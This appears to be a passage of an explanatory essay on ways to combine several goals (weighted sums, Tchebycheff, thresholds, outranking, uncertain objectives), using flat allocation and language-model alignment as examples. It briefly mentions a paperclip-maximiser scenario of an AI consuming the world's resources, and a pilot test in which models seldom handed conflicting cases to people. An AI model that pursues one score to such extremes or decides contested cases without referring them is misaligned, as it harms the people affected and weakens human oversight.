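*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the effect in a simple simulated task with a dented frontier. Across 11 sets of weights, the weighted sum found only the extreme solutions, while a method that kept the goals separate found all but one of the best trade-offs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites the classical result that if every weight is above zero, no other option can match the winner on every goal and beat it on one. So a weighted sum with positive weights never picks a plainly inferior flat, though it can overlook a balanced one.

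A single weighted score also doesn't distinguish what *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) calls "uniform mediocrity" from "single-dimension bottlenecks". With equal weights, a flat rated (5, 5, 5) gets the same score as one rated (9, 5, 1).

These limits come from adding the levels as they stand, not from using one number. If the program adds their square roots instead, the middling flat scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the others about 3.2 each. A common alternative is the Tchebycheff rule, which picks the option whose worst weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10) and weights of 0.5, it picks the middling flat, whose worst weighted shortfall is 3, compared with 5 for the others. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) notes that this rule can recover options that weighted sums miss.

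But the rule still needs weights. It also needs an ideal, which *GraphAllocBench* (2026) says is not readily available when a program learns by trial and error. One version, in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), rescales each goal by the highest and lowest results seen so far in training. In a housing program, the exchange rate between friendship and security would then depend on which flats the program had happened to see.

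### Rules that don't add the goods up

Other rules don't use a total, or at least don't use a single set of weights. The table applies five of them to two flats, P (friendship 8, security 4, justice 5) and Q (friendship 4, security 7, justice 6).

| Rule | What the town must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject any flat below 5 for security | A minimum | Q |
| Compare friendship first, the rest only to break ties | An order of the goods | P |
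| Keep every flat that no other beats overall | A ranking of the flats on each good | Both stay |
| Let the goods vote, with a 60 per cent majority | Town A's weights, used as votes | No verdict |
| Choose only if all reasonable weights agree | A range of weights, and levels with equal steps | No verdict |

**Minimum thresholds** stop a large gain in one good from making up for a disastrous level of another. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, want such hard limits for AI systems because a high score on one goal can mask a critical violation of another in a weighted sum. Setting a minimum only requires ranking the levels of each good. But minimums can't settle the choice if no flat passes or if several do. They also make tiny differences decisive. If the minimum for security is 5, a flat at 4.9 is ruled out however many friends live next door.

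Setting a minimum also trades one good for another. By choosing 5 rather than 4, the town takes four points of friendship from this family. *SURF* (2026) lists the constraint method among the standard ways of reducing several goals to one. The related Lagrangian method makes the trade explicit. It raises the weight on a good while that good is below its minimum and lowers it once the minimum is met, so the program works out an exchange rate between the goods that the town never stated.

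**Strict priority** needs even less information, but the lower-ranked goods hardly ever count. A hundredth of a point of friendship would outweigh any gain in security, which makes the exchange rate between them infinite. The town could treat friendship differences of less than one point as ties, but then the choices can go in a circle. Suppose three flats have friendship and security levels of (5.0, 1), (4.4, 2) and (3.8, 3). The second flat beats the first on security, and the third beats the second in the same way, but the first beats the third on friendship.

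**Keeping the undominated options**, as the algorithm at Hospital del Mar does with treatments, requires no exchange rate between goods, but it can keep too many options. If 1,000 flats had levels of each good that varied independently, about 7 flats would remain on average with two goods, 29 with three and 157 with five, and somebody would still have to choose among them.

**Outranking methods**, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, compare the flats in pairs. One flat outranks another if the goods on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, here 60 per cent. With Town A's weights, P leads on friendship (0.5) and Q leads on security and justice (0.3 + 0.2), so neither outranks the other. With Town B's weights, Q outranks P by 0.8 to 0.2. The town can also add a veto, so that no flat outranks another that leads it by, say, four points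 on any good. P's lead in friendship would then prevent Q from outranking it even in Town B.

These weights don't multiply levels, so the method avoids much of the criticism about scales. Recoding Q's friendship from 4 to 7 reversed the result of Town A's sum but leaves the votes unchanged. However, a narrow lead counts as much as a huge one until the veto applies. Majorities of goods, like majorities of towns, can also favor one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The veto partly restores the exchange rate because it sets how large a loss must be before the other goods can't make up for it.

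### When all reasonable weights agree

The last rule in the table can be used even though nobody knows the right weights. Suppose Towns A and B merge their housing offices and accept both towns' weights, and every mixture of the two, as reasonable. P leads by 0.9 with Town A's weights and Q leads by 1.0 with Town B's, so the rule gives no verdict.

No other flat dominates Flat R, the very secure one far from everyone (2, 8, 5), because R has the best security. But Q beats R by 0.9 with Town A's weights and by 0.2 with Town B's, so it also beats R with any mixture of the two. The office can therefore still drop R without settling the dispute between the towns.

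In the merged office, the exchange rate is now a range. A point of friendship is worth between 0.4 and 1.7 points of security, and the verdicts depend on those limits. If the office also accepted weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, R would score 6.8 to Q's 6.5 and come back into consideration. A cautious office that accepts almost any weights as reasonable will keep nearly every undominated flat on its list.

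The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a similar rule for people who can't reconcile their values. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), the rule admits only options that come first, or tie for first, under at least one mixture of the values. This would exclude the middling flat at (4, 4), which never comes first. A program that compared flats in pairs would keep it, since neither lopsided flat beats it under all weights. So two rules that both consider "all reasonable weights" can disagree about a balanced option.

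### Was one reward ever enough?

In 2021 researchers in reinforcement learning debated whether a single number could drive every kind of intelligence. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that perception, language, social skill and other abilities could emerge in a system that maximises one reward in a rich environment. For example, a robot that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues noted that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and treated learning with several separate goals as a special case.

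Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They pointed to the dents that linear weights can't reach, and to strict priority, which no single number can represent when levels vary continuously. They also argued that animals don't work from a single reward, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so any common currency in the brain has exchange rates that keep changing.

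The two sides were partly answering different questions. A machine that became brilliant at collecting pebbles would support the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, but it is also what Vamplew and colleagues feared. They compare it to the thought experiment in which an AI uses up the world's resources making paperclips. The argument about hunger is weaker than it looks, because a single score can include weights that change with circumstances.

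Their practical proposal has lasted better. A system first learns the best policies for many possible trade-offs. Someone then selects one, reviews the results, and selects another if necessary. Town A could change its weights overnight without retraining the program and see what it would give up with each change. Selecting a policy still implies an exchange rate between the goods, but people can inspect it.

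*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* identified a different limit in the same year. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a program has to house two sisters in the same district, north or south, and earns a separate reward for each placement. For north-north to score higher than north-south, placing the second sister in the north must earn more than placing her in the south. For south-south to score higher than south-north, it must earn less. The contradiction disappears if the program's record of the situation includes where the first sister lives. The paper also provides efficient ways for designers to check whether a reward can express a task and, if so, to construct one.

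### Several goals in language models

Recent work on chatbots gives a concrete example of the problem. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one, and the network units that promoted one goal often suppressed the other.

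A positive weight doesn't even guarantee that training will improve a goal. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small training step raises a goal only if, among the model's current answers, that goal tends to rise with the total score. Suppose accuracy and conciseness each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, because the longer answers are more often right. If accuracy has a weight of 0.3 and conciseness 0.7, accuracy's covariance with the total is

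0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05

Training will therefore make the model less accurate, although its designers are paying it to be accurate.

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining goals, including the weighted sum, the Lagrangian method and a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. On one small model, eight of them improved conciseness and clarity but harmed accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On another small model, only the weighted sum harmed accuracy in this way. So replacing the weighted sum may help, but how much depends on the model. Their own method raises the weight of any goal whose covariance falls below a target. On a set of maths problems, its final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the weighted sum.

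Lu, Wang and colleagues also change the weights during training. One of their methods multiplies the whole weighted total by a bonus when the model reaches a new undominated result, which leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. Another, for cases where nobody has stated preferences, shifts weight towards the goals whose training currently contributes most. That may be an efficient way to teach a model mathematics, but if a town used it for friendship and justice, the exchange rate between them would depend on which was easier to teach.

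The choice of weights still affects the results. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares two versions of a model on the same sexually explicit request. The version trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refuses outright, while the one trained with 0.5 declines the explicit content but offers a milder romantic scene. Better training can avoid needless losses, but a company still has to decide which of these answers its users should get.

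### Objectives with room for doubt

Eckersley argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes at all. The argument starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and uses a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Each of these judgments seems plausible:

1. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
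2. Making those happy people slightly happier, and adding many others whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
3. If enough people have joined, sharing wellbeing equally, at a level just above that of the newcomers, is at least as good.
4. Making everyone slightly happier after that is an improvement.

Judgments 2 to 4 imply that a huge population whose members have lives barely worth living is better than the original one. That contradicts judgment 1, so every complete ranking must reject at least one of the four. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because they hold the same conflicting judgments.

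Some philosophers respond by rejecting one of the four judgments. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much, and proposes making the objective uncertain instead. In one version, the system may treat two outcomes as impossible to rank. At least two of the four judgments must then stay open, because if only one were open, the other three would settle it. In another version, the system gives each comparison a probability. Since every complete ranking breaks at least one judgment, the four chances of being wrong add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one must be 25 per cent or more.

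Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise refer the choice to a supervisor. Suppose an office is 70 per cent confident in Town A's weights and 30 per cent confident in Town B's. P is then 70 per cent likely to be the better flat, a lead of 40 points. If the required margin is 50 points, the program refers the choice to a supervisor.

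This is more honest than a score of 6.2 against 5.3, but the rankings to which the office assigned probabilities still contain exchange rates. Eckersley objects similarly to schemes in which rival ethical theories vote or combine their scores. The impossibility proof is less worrying for a housing office than for a government planning for future generations. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom and fairness, but a circle of judgments about population size doesn't show that judgments about flats P and Q also form a circle.

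### Looking for a better version of an option

London and Mohseni offer a way to resolve conflicts between goods, sometimes without an exchange rate. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and each want all of it. When they think about why, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The description "divide the orange" was too coarse because it didn't specify how to divide it. Giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind gets each of them nearly everything they wanted.

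Their model treats this as splitting an option into more specific versions. It assumes that a person's current rating of an option equals the average rating she expects to give it after thinking further. If the versions differ in value, she can choose the better one instead of accepting the average. For example, a plan rated 6 might have two equally likely versions worth 4 and 8. Thinking first would raise the value of her choice from 6 to 8. When thinking takes time or effort, she should continue only while the expected gain outweighs it.

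The same can happen with several values. "Give the family flat P" could mean giving them the flat as it is, or also fitting a reinforced door and offering flat Q to the household that has waited longest. If these changes raise P's security from 4 to 7 and its justice from 5 to 6, the new version scores 8 for friendship, 7 for security and 6 for justice, against Q's 4, 7 and 6. It is better for friendship and equal on the other two, so Towns A and B can agree on it without agreeing on weights.

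London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive probability, but they assume that the person already assigns some probability to a range of outcomes in which one version beats all the alternatives on every value. The chance of a discovery could be one in a million, so the theorem doesn't show that dilemmas can usually be resolved this way. The new door also costs money. If the office would otherwise have spent that money on a ramp for another family, it has shifted the trade-off to them. Still, a housing officer might suggest the door, which a program that only scores the options it receives will never do.

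### Leaving the choice to people

Chang's view of hard choices suggests that a program should settle the clear cases and leave the rest to people, who can commit themselves to one side. Vamplew and colleagues recommend something similar for unforeseen situations. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should try to reach a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, there may be no time for either, so the system has to act at once and report what it did.

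The program first has to recognise which cases to pass on. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 test prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between legitimate groups or missing information, and gave them to four language models. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, for example by asking whether the user had authorisation, and about as many handled it partly. The percentage is weak evidence about everyday use, because the prompts were artificial and the test was a small pilot. Still, the result suggests that models won't reliably ask for help when they need it.

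A housing program could use a simpler signal and refer a case to a person whenever the scores are close. The number of referrals would then depend on a margin measured in the same disputed points. P and Q, for example, would be referred if the margin were one point but not if it were half a point.

It also matters who receives the case. If the family chooses between P and Q, the people who will live with the choice make it, and nobody needs to state a rate. If two families want the same flat, an officer must decide, and may trade friendship against security at a rate that neither family can see. Eckersley warns that people often miss important ethical principles and are too slow to question decision-support tools. An officer who sees "P: 6.2, Q: 5.3" at the top of the file will probably choose P. The officer would judge more independently if the file described each flat and left out the totals.

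### Written principles

Town A could also replace its weights with instructions: every family must have a door that locks, families should be kept near the people they depend on, and safety comes first if somebody has threatened them. If flat P's poor door does lock, these instructions lead to P in the ordinary case and to Q when there is a threat. The town's two sets of weights gave the same results, but the instructions need no levels, and a tenant can dispute them without learning arithmetic.

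Written instructions work less well when they conflict or run out. They don't settle whether P should go to a family whose frail grandmother lives beside it or to another household that has waited three years for it. A person or a machine has to interpret them. If a language model does this, its training may bring back a single score. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses written principles to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgments train a reward model, which gives answers a numerical score, and the chatbot learns to maximise that score.

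A model that reads the instructions afresh each time may still trade the goods at a steady rate. The town could test this by giving it several hundred pairs of flats, one nearer friends and one with a better door, and moving the friends a little further away each time until the model switches to the flat with the better door. If it always switches at about the same distance, it has an exchange rate that the town can publish and dispute. If the switching point moves whenever someone rewords the application, the model has no stable rate, but similar families will get different flats for no reason anyone could give them.
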